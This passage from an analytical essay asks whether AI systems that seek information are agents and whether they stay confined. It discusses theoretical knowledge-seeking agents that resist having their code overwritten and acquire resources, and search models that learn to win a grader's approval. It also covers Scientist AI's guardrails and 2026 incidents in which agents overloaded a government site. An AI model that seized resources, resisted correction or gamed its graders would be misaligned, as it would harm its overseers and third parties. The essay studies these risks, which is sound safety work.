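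So the second premise isn't true of all definitions. The Index and Rashid require effects, and a thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition without a model of anything. A defender can still say that choosing by expected results explains most of what is distinctive about agents, including their ability to cope with changes and to find routes their designers didn't foresee. This defence seems right for anyone concerned with unforeseen behaviour, but it has less force for someone deciding who is responsible for a cancelled purchase.

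### How active inference treats planning to learn

Although active inference gives information a value of its own, its leading writers treat planning to learn as a mark of agency only with qualifications.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues contrast generative AI, which learns passively from data, with living organisms. An organism uses its model of the world to stay alive, so the model has to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action". The organism keeps testing its best model by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues argue is essential for genuine understanding. According to the article's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), purposive interaction also gives organisms "a sense of mattering".

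This only partly supports counting information-seeking toward agency. Acting to test a model is central to the contrast, and an information-seeking system does this whenever it makes a query to check a guess. But the contrast is mainly about understanding, and the interactions Pezzulo and colleagues have in mind also have pragmatic value because they keep the organism alive. A system with no preferences over outcomes could test its model, but the outcomes would not matter to it. *The Problem of Meaning* similarly proposes that minimising expected free energy, which includes both epistemic and pragmatic value, could give an artificial agent a norm of its own.

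In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues sort behaviour into three kinds. Reactive behaviour responds to a stimulus without anticipating results, as a thermostat does. "Sentient" behaviour, which in their technical sense needn't involve feelings, comes from planning by expected free energy. Intentional behaviour also aims at "a particular future endpoint or goal state". The planner works backwards from that state and rules out any step that would make it unreachable. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might show sentient behaviour and mammals intentional behaviour.

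Expected free energy includes the information a plan is expected to yield, so under this scheme a system that plans in order to learn is more than merely reactive. Such planning is not enough for intentional behaviour, which Friston and colleagues link to more complex forms of agency, because their intended end states are hidden states of the world, such as a position in a maze. Knowing whether a house is in the flood zone is not such a state unless the system's model of the world includes the system's own records.

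The flood-risk system may still need intentions to get its answer. If its goal is for the office to release the records, and it works backward from that goal to filing a request form and then to opening the account the form requires, it is planning toward a state of the world. Longer inquiries probably need this kind of planning, unlike questions that one search can answer, so the system comes closer to intentional behaviour as its questions get harder.

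A simulation in the same paper also bears on the argument against counting information seeking toward agency. It imitates an experiment in which brain cells in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. Whenever the simulated agent missed the ball, it received random input on all its channels. The agent had no intended end state, but it learned that misses led to observations it couldn't predict and planned to avoid them, so it moved the paddle to the ball and kept the rally going. It played well on a small court but struggled on a harder one, where a second agent whose intended state was hitting the ball became proficient in under three minutes of game time.

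The first agent controlled where the ball went, even though it wasn't trying to win, because rallies were the only part of the game it could make sense of. Its success depended heavily on the state of the world. The second premise of the argument against counting information-seeking as agency holds when a system seeks information about a fact it doesn't change, but fails when the system can make its observations clearer by changing what it observes.

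### What tool use changed

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argued that language models, which many people then described as passive predictors, were passive only to a degree. Responding to an early version of Pezzulo and colleagues' article, Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that a model's text already affected the world, because people followed its advice, other software used its output, and some of what it wrote ended up on the web. The models mostly lacked a way to perceive these effects, which fed back through the training of the next model, about once a year. The paper named real-time web search, then new in Bing Chat and Google Bard, as a minimal way to close this loop between action and perception.

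Tool use has since closed the short loop. A model that makes a tool call receives the result within seconds and can use it to choose its next call. Training can now include this loop too, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models when and how to call tools, as *Position* describes. Kulveit and colleagues mainly had in mind a longer loop, in which a model's actions in use feed into its later training. Neither change closes that loop, which requires developers to train on records of those actions.

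The short loop also differs between tools. A model that searches gets feedback on how its choice of words affected what it read, while a model that edits a file and runs a test gets feedback on how its edit affected the program. Search therefore gives a model practice at predicting the results of its own choices, which the argument for counting information-seeking as agency depends on, but little experience of changing things.

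### Four test cases

Four examples help show which features matter: a camera's autofocus, a rover choosing which rock to sample, a scholar in a library, and a model searching a frozen copy of the web. The table applies three of the definitions to them, which extends Rashid's criteria beyond the AI systems the paper covers.

| Case | Adapts if its actions have different results (Kenton and colleagues) | Coordinates reasoning and external tools toward a goal (*Position*) | Criteria it meets (Rashid) |
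|---|---|---|---|
| Autofocus | only together with its designers | no | none, or barely |
| Rover | yes, if it plans from a model | yes | changes something, chooses its means, hard to undo |
| Scholar | yes | yes | chooses her means |
| Model with frozen copy | yes, if someone tells it of the change | yes | chooses its means |

A simple autofocus moves the lens a little, checks whether the image has more contrast, and then continues or reverses. It acts to get a clearer image and doesn't change the scene. By both arguments, it has little or no agency. It doesn't steer the outside world, and it doesn't need a model of what its movements will do, because it just tries one and checks the result.

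Suppose a repairer connects the lens motor backwards. This kind of autofocus would still find the focus, because it would reverse after one step the wrong way. A more sophisticated kind, which calculates the direction and distance from a single reading, would drive the lens further out of focus. The simpler kind recovers by following the same rule as before, so it hasn't adapted its policy either. Its designers would have wired or programmed it differently had they known the motor would be reversed, which is why Kenton and colleagues would count the autofocus as an agent only together with the process that created it, as they do a thermostat.

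Autofocus is a problem for the view that all information-seeking counts toward agency. The argument for counting information-seeking applies to planning, so it does not cover autofocus, which seeks information without planning.

A rover has enough power to drill one more rock. It estimates a 50% chance that rock A contains clay and a 90% chance that rock B does. If drilling shows for certain whether a rock contains clay, the rover expects to learn more from A, where it is more uncertain, so it drives there. If it learns that its drill can't get through A's surface, it should go to B instead. A rover that does so passes Kenton and colleagues' test.

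The rover is the hardest case for the argument against counting information-seeking toward agency. Its success doesn't depend on whether the rock contains clay, so by the second premise it isn't steering. Yet it crosses rough ground and leaves a permanent hole. One could count the driving and drilling toward agency but not the interest in clay. Then almost every information-seeking step beyond recall would count, because almost every one gets its information by acting on something. Alternatively, one could say the drilling doesn't count because its purpose is knowledge, but then a machine that drills holes in another planet has no agency. The first option is more sensible, but it gives up most of the classification claim.

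A scholar who spends a year in a library may change almost nothing outside it. She might still learn a language to read one source, or work out from a footnote that a letter should be in a different archive. It would be odd to say that none of this draws on her agency. Someone who argues that seeking information doesn't count toward agency can reply that she is an agent because of everything else she does, and that people assume this when they think about her reading. This reply is hard to dismiss because nobody can imagine a scholar without the rest of her life.

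The two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about a model that searches a stored copy of the web. Such a model can read pages but not alter them, and its queries reach only its operator's machines. It has no agency under the first argument because it steers nothing outside itself, but it has a good deal under the second if it can plan a long search and change its approach when a line of inquiry fails.

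Suppose the copy is small enough to fit into the model's prompt. The model could then look through it by reasoning alone, without an external tool. Under *Position*'s definition, it would stop being an agent, although it might follow the same leads in the same order. It seems strange for agency to depend on where the text is stored. Both versions involve planning, and if the version with the tool has any agency, that is probably where it lies.

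### Much planning, little effect

The frozen-copy case suggests a middle position, in which information-seeking systems can have a lot of agency in how they plan but little in what they affect. Several existing schemes allow for this position. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the predecessor of Staufer and colleagues' catalogue, lists directness of impact separately from goal-directedness and long-term planning. Lassiter and Bent survey ways of measuring five dimensions of "agenticness", including autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and interaction with the environment.

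Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out such a scheme in the most detail. They give systems a grade of up to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a 3 for efficacy and a 4 for goal complexity, while AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, gets a 1 and a 2. A system that can only observe gets a 0 for efficacy in any environment. The frozen-copy model would presumably get a 0 for efficacy and perhaps a 3 or 4 for goal complexity, since it can break a question into parts and pursue each.

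Both arguments are appealing because each is roughly right about one dimension of the profile, one about efficacy and the other about planning. The profile is also more useful than a single label because different grades call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use efficacy to judge how much harm a system could do, and goal complexity to judge how hard it will be to check whether the system is doing what people want.

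Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme leaves open whether a zero on one dimension rules out agency. They state that something "not able to interact with and influence an environment" isn't an agent, yet their scale describes the lowest level of efficacy as an "AI agent" that can only observe. If the dimensions combine like factors in a product, a zero on any of them means no agency, however good the planning. But if they are separate scores, the frozen-copy model can still be an agent with a low score on one dimension.

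Whether seeking information should count toward agency depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system is dangerous only if it combines affordances, goals and intelligence. This treats the three like factors in a product, so a true zero for efficacy is reassuring to someone estimating immediate danger. It doesn't reassure someone who has to oversee the system's reasoning, because a long and intricate search is just as hard to follow whether or not it changes anything.

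A system that only observes can still influence its future inputs by choosing what to observe. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring efficacy by "empowerment", which is how much a system's actions can influence its own future inputs. They say it is close to zero for systems that only observe, since these can't modify anything. That holds for a fixed camera but not for one that can turn. A camera that can point in eight directions, each with a recognisably different view, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment without changing anything it observes. A model that can open any of a million different stored pages has about 20 bits.

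Empowerment thus treats control over what a system sees like control over what happens. This makes it a poor measure of the harm a system could do, because the frozen-copy model would outrank a machine with a single switch that opens a dam. But it is a fairly good measure of how much a system decides about its own inquiry, because it separates a system that chooses what to look at from one that watches whatever is put in front of it. The lowest level of efficacy covers both, although only the first has the kind of agency described by the argument for counting information seeking as agency.

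Systems that seek information often have more than "little effect" on the world. That description fits the frozen-copy model while it is searching, but not the rover, or a flood-risk system that registers accounts and files records requests. Any system that reports its findings to a person also has an effect through that person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, a 2 for efficacy because its answers could influence what people think and decide. The flood-risk system's largest effect may well be on whether someone buys a house. This effect comes from giving the answer rather than looking for it, so it doesn't show that looking is a form of steering. It does mean that the system as a whole rarely scores zero for efficacy.

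With those corrections, the middle position is more convincing than either argument alone. The classification claim is true of systems that gather information by a fixed routine, such as autofocus or basic retrieval, but on any definition that tests for planning, it is false of systems that choose and revise their own inquiries. Definitions that require a system to affect its environment can still exclude some of these systems, but only while they do little more than read.

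The two dimensions also differ in how easily they change. A system's ability to plan comes mostly from its training, whereas its efficacy depends largely on the tools it can use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have very different profiles in different settings. If an operator connects the frozen-copy model to a live email account, its efficacy rises immediately. The model can already break a goal into steps and try another route when one fails, and it can use the same skills on people.

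## Whether a system that only wants to know stays confined to finding out

A model with a live email account could use its planning skills for much more than asking questions. The confinement claim is that a system built to act only to gain information won't do this. The main argument against the claim has four steps.

1. The system picks whatever it expects to improve its knowledge most.
2. Wider access, more computing power and staying switched on often improve knowledge.
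3. Nothing in the system's aim counts against getting them.
4. So, if it is able to get them, it will.

Access and computing power would be instrumental goals here, because the system pursues them only as a means to something else. In the best-known example, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It turns the solar system into computers, including the matter in the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. (Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, but this doesn't test the argument, which concerns a machine that has no other goal and can take whatever it needs.) Bostrom's machine does everything for the sake of information, so a rule that it may act only for that purpose wouldn't stop it.

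### Agents that value only knowledge

Researchers have defined theoretical agents that fit the first step exactly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed one that needs no teacher or rewards and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent starts with a weighted list of possible worlds, each a program that takes in actions and returns observations. As it acts, it shifts weight toward the worlds that predicted what it saw.

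Orseau's original agent looked for the observations it expected least. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, noise can distract an agent like this. In 2013, Orseau and others published a version that looks for information gain instead. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of several theoretical agents, defines the gain from an observation $e$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}(e)=H\big(w(\cdot\mid h)\big)-H\big(w(\cdot\mid h,e)\big)$$

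Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen so far, $w$ is its set of weights, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how widely the weights are spread. If the weights are spread equally over eight worlds, the entropy is 3 bits. An observation that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit.

The agent maximises expected information gain, which is never negative, although a single observation can leave the agent less sure than it was. This is the same quantity as the epistemic part of expected free energy, but calculated over whole worlds instead of hidden states. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) makes the connection by describing both kinds of agent in a common notation.

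This agent, like the purely epistemic system that files the records request, ranks actions only by how much information they provide. It would break into a surveyor's office to gain 1.1 bits rather than read the surveyor's website to gain 1 bit.

### Why these agents don't fool themselves

An agent that values certain observations could fake them. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent chooses a program, and the box runs it on each observation before passing the result on. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would reprogram it.

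- A reward-seeking agent has the box report the highest possible reward for ever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it starts no later than when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to observe a certain series of things, has the box show it that series if this is quicker than earning it.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict.
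- A knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the world from the output of a program it wrote itself, so it doesn't keep using the box.

The flood-risk system could build its own delusion box by writing "the house is outside the zone" in a file and reading it back. That would suit a prediction seeker but not a knowledge seeker.

Ring and Orseau give only informal arguments for most of these results. Unlike the knowledge seeker in the formula above, theirs tries to rule out possible worlds with as much total weight as it can, which amounts to looking for surprises. The result probably holds for information gain too, because the agent still has nothing to learn from its own program.

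They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, since it is the only one of the four with an interest in the world outside the box. That interest is useful against self-deception but makes the agent harder to confine, because an agent that can't satisfy its goal with made-up observations has to keep going back to the world for real ones.

In the second half of the paper, the world can also alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, a reward seeker's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge seeker doesn't come to aim only at survival, because staying intact alone teaches it nothing. But it does try to survive, since it can't go on choosing informative actions if something overwrites its code. This supports the argument's claim about staying switched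 on.

### Exploring enough to become optimal

Agents that explore without limit are also a danger to themselves. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about agents that explore in order to earn reward. Such an agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in any computable world, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. An agent in a trap can therefore still count as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from there.

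The theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated.

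The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it tries something ten times and then stops. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which an eleventh try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has to be optimal in that world too, so it has to make the eleventh try and, by the same reasoning, every later one. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

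The event could be harm to something other than the agent, such as the destruction of the county's archive, if the agent keeps getting chances to cause it.

The theorem gives the confinement argument less support than this may suggest, because it covers only agents that must succeed in every computable world. An agent that maximises expected reward, given its beliefs, has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date will never come. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so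 it sticks to the first action.

A knowledge seeker wouldn't settle on the safe action, because it has nothing left to learn from it. It can still learn a little from the other action, and it gives up nothing by trying because it doesn't value the reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) presents this focus as a strength, since concentrating on exploration helps these agents learn about their surroundings more effectively. Danger to the agent itself can still make it cautious, because it can't learn once it is destroyed, but danger to anyone else has no such effect unless it also threatens what the agent can learn.

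Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to have a mentor, who might be a person, explore instead of the agent. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor for a while, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Because the mentor decides what to try, the agent's safety depends on how careful the mentor is.

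### Changing the thing the question is about

A system can also become better informed by changing what it was asked about so that the answer is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about any AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, since one good strategy is to make the world more predictable.

Whether this raises the system's score depends on how the system scores itself. Suppose the buyer asks whether the house will be in the flood zone next year. The county is revising its map, and the system assigns each result a probability of 1/2, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. It could persuade the county to drop the revision, which would leave the house outside the zone.

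If the system scores itself by how much surer it is at the end than at the start, this plan gains the full bit, as much as finding a draft of the new map. If it uses epistemic value as active inference defines it, the plan gains nothing, because that measure compares the system's belief after an observation with its forecast under the same plan, which already has the house staying outside the zone. Knowledge-seeking agents are also fairly safe from this problem, because they seek to learn which program their world is running, and no action changes that.

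Neither measure removes every reason to interfere. If the system thinks its letter has a 50% chance of stopping the revision, then seeing whether the letter works can give it up to 1 bit of information. A system that values information can therefore have a reason to try things just because it can't predict the result.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a systematic way to look for such reasons. It uses a diagram of a system's decision, its score and the variables that matter, with arrows showing what influences what, to distinguish several kinds of incentive. A variable has *value of information* if the system would do better by observing it before deciding. It has *value of control* if the system would do better by setting it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that setting a variable here means choosing the rule by which it depends on other things. The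 system has an *instrumental control incentive* if it can raise its score by influencing the variable. This is possible only if the arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the score.

For the flood-risk system, the decision is which letter to send to the county. Arrows run from the letter to the time staff spend on it, from that time to the reply, from the reply to the system's answer, and from the answer to the score. The zone on the day the buyer asked has an arrow to the reply and another to the score, which compares the answer with the zone. An arrow also runs from the letter to a backlog in the office's other work, but no arrow leaves the backlog.

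| Variable | Can the letter affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Reason to influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone on the day the buyer asked | no | yes | no |
| Staff time spent on the letter | yes | yes | yes |
| The county's reply | yes | yes | yes |
| Backlog in the office's other work | yes | no | no |
| Next year's zone, if the question is about next year | yes | yes | yes |

The system has no reason to influence the zone on the day of the question because nothing it does now can change the past. Asking about a fixed date, as with Golden's `initially` goals, therefore protects the fact itself but not the people who hold the evidence. The system still has a reason to take up more of their time or to press them for a quicker reply. It has no reason to cause the backlog and none to avoid it, which is the meaning of the argument's claim that nothing in the aim counts against such effects.

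When the system later decides what to tell the buyer, both the zone and the reply have value of information. Fixing the reply at "outside the zone" regardless of the truth would make it useless as evidence, but making the reply more careful would make it better evidence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) illustrates this with a step count. Forcing the count to a fixed number has no value, but controlling how it responds to other things can have value. A knowledge seeker avoids the delusion box for much the same reason, since it has no use for evidence that it wrote itself. But it may have a strong interest in reorganising the county's records to make them better evidence.

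These diagrams show which incentives are possible, not how strong they are or whether a system will notice them. A diagram can also miss an incentive if its designer leaves out an arrow, for example by forgetting that an enquiry can lead an employee to correct the map.

### How much one question is worth

Bostrom's machine is working on a hard problem that more computers could plausibly help solve. The answer to the flood-risk question is probably in a filing cabinet, and more computing won't retrieve it. So the claim that power improves knowledge holds much better for some questions than for others, and a designer can choose which questions to give the system.

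A yes-or-no question also has limited value to a system that wants only the answer. If the system believes one answer with probability $p$, its remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A system's remaining uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when it is 50% confident in an answer, 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 at 99% and 0.01 at 99.9%. No plan can be expected to gain more information about the question than this, so at 99% even taking over a data centre has an expected gain of at most 0.08 bits.

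A system with no penalty for acting will still act to gain 0.08 bits, because stopping gains it nothing. Ordinary evidence never makes it exactly 100% certain, so it always has something left to check. Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, which could go on recounting them forever.

Adding a small penalty for each action to the system's aim changes this completely. Suppose each action has to gain more than 0.1 bits to be worth taking. Once the system is about 98.7% sure, its remaining uncertainty is below 0.1 bits, so it stops, whatever actions are available. This seems the best simple reply to the argument, because the penalty applies to every action and doesn't require anyone to list the harms a system might do.

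A flat penalty of 0.1 bits per action favours a few big steps over many small ones. Suppose the system is 90% sure. Three web searches would together gain 0.40 bits, and a records request that occupies the county office for a week would gain the full 0.47. After the penalty, the searches are worth 0.10 bits and the request 0.37, so the system files the request. To prevent that, the designer has to set a higher penalty for the request than for a search, which again requires estimating effects on other people. The penalty also doesn't help if the system can change it, or if the question is so broad that the next action always gains more than 0.1 bits, as might happen with "How do rivers behave?"

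### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues avoid the argument's first step by building a Predictor that estimates probabilities and doesn't pick actions. The hard part is ensuring that training doesn't produce a system that picks its answers for their effects.

One danger is that a model trained to continue human text may also learn to imitate human goals. The 2026 design therefore records a seller's claim that a house is safe as something a particular person said on a particular date. That the house is safe is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to treat its truth as one possible explanation of the seller's words, alongside the seller's wish to sell. A user can then ask how likely it is that the house is safe, and not just what a seller would say about it.

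Another danger is feedback from the Predictor's answers to its training. Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of an answer. Observations made after release can go into a larger dataset for a later run, but the data are fixed within each run, so making the world more predictable wouldn't improve the Predictor's score.

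The rule also forbids developers to choose between saved versions by how well their forecasts turned out in use, though a company would normally regard that as sensible quality control. A forecast can come true because people acted on it, so picking the version with the best record can reward influence.

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this:

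$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible Predictors can be sorted into groups by their training score. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training can raise it a thousandfold, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

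The proof takes only a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 danger signs for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is doubtful because a Predictor that consistently underrates one kind of harm would miss it with every user, and such a bias could be fairly common. Bengio likewise argued in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part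 of the space of predictors. That is reassuring only if training doesn't favor that part, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ measures how much it does.

### Who runs the experiments

Scientist AI is also supposed to help with research, which needs new data. In the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues, the AI keeps a set of competing theories, weighted by how well they explain the data. A separate generator proposes experiments, and people carry them out or simulate them. The results go into the dataset, and the cycle repeats.

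The generator is the part that most resembles a knowledge seeker, because it favours experiments with a high expected information gain. But it samples experiments instead of always choosing the best. If one experiment would gain 1 bit and another 0.9, and the generator samples in proportion to the gain, it proposes the first 53% of the time and the second 47%. An experiment that is slightly more informative but much more harmful is therefore not always proposed. It would still be proposed often, so Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail, in which Scientist AI estimates whether a proposed experiment is dangerous or unethical.

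They also see that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information. They would exclude such tampering from the experiments it may consider, and have it reason about an imagined world in which its own computations play no part. This is sensible, but someone has to define tampering, and asking an archivist to tidy up the records before searching them might or might not count.

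In the 2026 version, the code around the Predictor can also search and use tools, so people don't necessarily carry out every step. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, describes a guardrail that withholds any answer whose predicted risk is too high. The guardrail measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would change the predicted log-odds of a specified harm. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, so if the designers set the limit at 0.5, the system withholds the answer.

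The guardrail checks only for harms that its designers named. If they named only deaths and large financial losses, it would allow a records request that wastes a week of the county's time. Bengio and colleagues also assume that staying silent is the safe choice, which may not be true if the buyer is about to sign a contract for a house that floods.

In this design, confinement depends on the code around the Predictor. If the code runs up to ten searches and shows any further suggestions to a person, the system is confined in much the same way as Karnofsky's tool. If the code instead repeatedly queries the Predictor for the available action that would teach it the most, and carries out that action, the result is a knowledge-seeking agent built around an honest Predictor, and the four-step argument applies to it. The safety argument covers only the Predictor, so it leaves out the code that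 makes the system seek knowledge.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the plan doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded, and predicts that it will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also doubts, on practical and theoretical grounds, that the method would work, and questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 paper partly answers this last point, because its Predictor does model the effects of its own answers. It is still unknown whether the method works at scale. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that building honesty into an AI requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed. Even if so, anyone who wants the full version has to train it from scratch, because Scientist AI's developers don't plan to start from an existing language model. Some critics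 expect it to arrive too late to matter, because other developers are improving their agents so quickly.

### Systems that don't maximise knowledge

Most AI systems that look things up today are language models, and nobody trained them to maximise information gain. Bengio and colleagues themselves hold that a model trained only to predict human text isn't goal-directed. If so, the first step of the argument is false for such a model, and the conclusions about knowledge-seeking agents don't follow.

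Some evidence supports this reply. In the block-stacking tests described earlier, most models took too few measurements, whereas a pure knowledge seeker would have kept measuring as long as it had anything to learn. The models were mostly from 2024, and newer ones may well be more thorough. But even a thorough model that stops searching once it has a good answer is acting much more like the system with a cost per action than like one that wants to know everything about the task.

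The reply doesn't show that these models will stay confined to finding out. Bengio and colleagues add that developers usually make a language model goal-directed afterwards, by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, software can use the model in a goal-directed way by putting a goal into the prompt at every step. The goal may then have little to do with knowledge. If developers reward a search model whenever a grader accepts its answer, training favours whatever gets answers accepted, which may or may not involve finding the truth.

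Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear cub by giving it fish. The cub learns tricks, but the adult bear may realise that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. A search model could similarly learn that convincing the grader is easier than getting a reply from the county. Confinement would then fail even though the model had no desire for knowledge, which is closer to the case of the reward seeker with its delusion box than to that of Bostrom's machine.

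The model may also learn nothing so general. Bengio and colleagues allow that a simple agent may merely associate reward with doing what people ask, and think a smarter one is more likely to understand more deeply where the reward comes from. A model that has learned only good research habits would search, read, check and stop, without having learned what these steps are for. Its training score wouldn't distinguish it from a model that works for the grader's approval, as long as honest research is the easiest way to get that approval. The difference would show when honest research is blocked, for instance when the engineer's report is behind a login that the system doesn't have.

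## What AI systems have done while looking for information

In 2026, AI systems looking for information ran into obstacles much like that login, and some tried to get past them. Most of their tasks were ordinary, such as finding a school statistic. Other incidents that year involved systems doing something other than looking for information, so they are weak evidence about whether information-seeking stays confined. Plain searching and reading also had effects, although most of the rules about effects treat these activities as harmless.

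### Reading that burdens a site

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has measured how automated reading affects its operations. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand has grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The bandwidth used to download these files rose by 50%. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* attributes the rise to crawlers, programs that copy material in bulk to train AI models.

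Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) explains that bots' requests are more likely to reach the core data centre. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia can serve from nearby copies, but crawlers read everything. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

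These figures show that reading can burden a website, but they cover all bots, including crawlers that collect training data and aren't trying to answer a question. Like a crawler, a system with a question to answer often reads pages that few people visit, such as the flood history of a single street. A few such requests add almost no load, so the burden depends on how many the system sends.

*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 17, 2026, agents apparently looking up school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. Their question seems to have needed only about eight figures, two for each of four states. The site identifies years, measures and states by code numbers, and the agents often found the right code by trying numbers in order. Many agents may also have been working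 on the same question, which would have multiplied the requests. The agents sent many more requests than a person would have, but the Department said it had noticed no impact on its services.

### Pages that searches leave behind

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of how its model Claude Opus 4.6 did on this test, and reported that agents' searches had left lasting traces on the web. Some shopping sites create a page for every search, with the query in the page's address, even if they sell nothing that matches. They apparently do this to attract people who later search for the same words. Agents working on BrowseComp had left fragments of its questions on such sites, in pages that search engines could list. Later agents came across these pages, and one correctly worked out that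 other AI agents had searched for the same puzzle.

The pages contained queries rather than answers, so they probably gave later agents little help. But the agents added something permanent to the web just by searching, which HTTP would normally class as safe and a tool's label would class as read-only.

A trace like this can also mislead. Suppose the flood-risk system searches for the address together with "seller wrong about flood zone", and a site turns the query into a page. The next buyer's system may find that page and treat it as a sign that somebody has reason to doubt the seller. If enough systems run the same search, their searches could be mistaken for evidence that the seller is wrong.

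### What a query gives away

To search for something, a system has to describe what it is looking for, so whoever receives the query learns something about the person asking. Both what the recipient learns and what the system learns can be measured in bits. Suppose a town has 1,024 houses, and the owner of a map site has no idea which one a user is interested in. If the system asks a yes-or-no question about one house, the query gives the owner log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, while the reply gives the system at most 1 bit. Most site owners have no use for this information, but the seller of the house would.

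The recipient of a series of queries can learn more from the series than from any single query. A search for a house's address might come from a neighbour. If the same user then looks up past floods there and the rules for withdrawing an offer, it is fairly clear that they are a buyer thinking of withdrawing because of the flood risk.

The Education Department case shows how much outsiders can learn about an agent's task from its requests. The agents had fetched pages through a public web archive in Portugal, which kept the requests. Cable and colleagues could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, but they worked out from codes in the requests that the agents were looking for figures on counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states for the 2017–2018 school year. This matched one question in DeepSearchQA, a set of search tasks that Google publishes. The question was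 harmless, but a company researching a takeover could reveal its plans in the same way.

If a system downloads flood data for a whole town instead of a single house, the site's owner can't tell which house it is researching, but the server has to send about a thousand times as much data. Limiting what queries reveal can therefore conflict with limiting the burden on the site, unless the operator already has a stored copy of the data.

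### A warning from 2021

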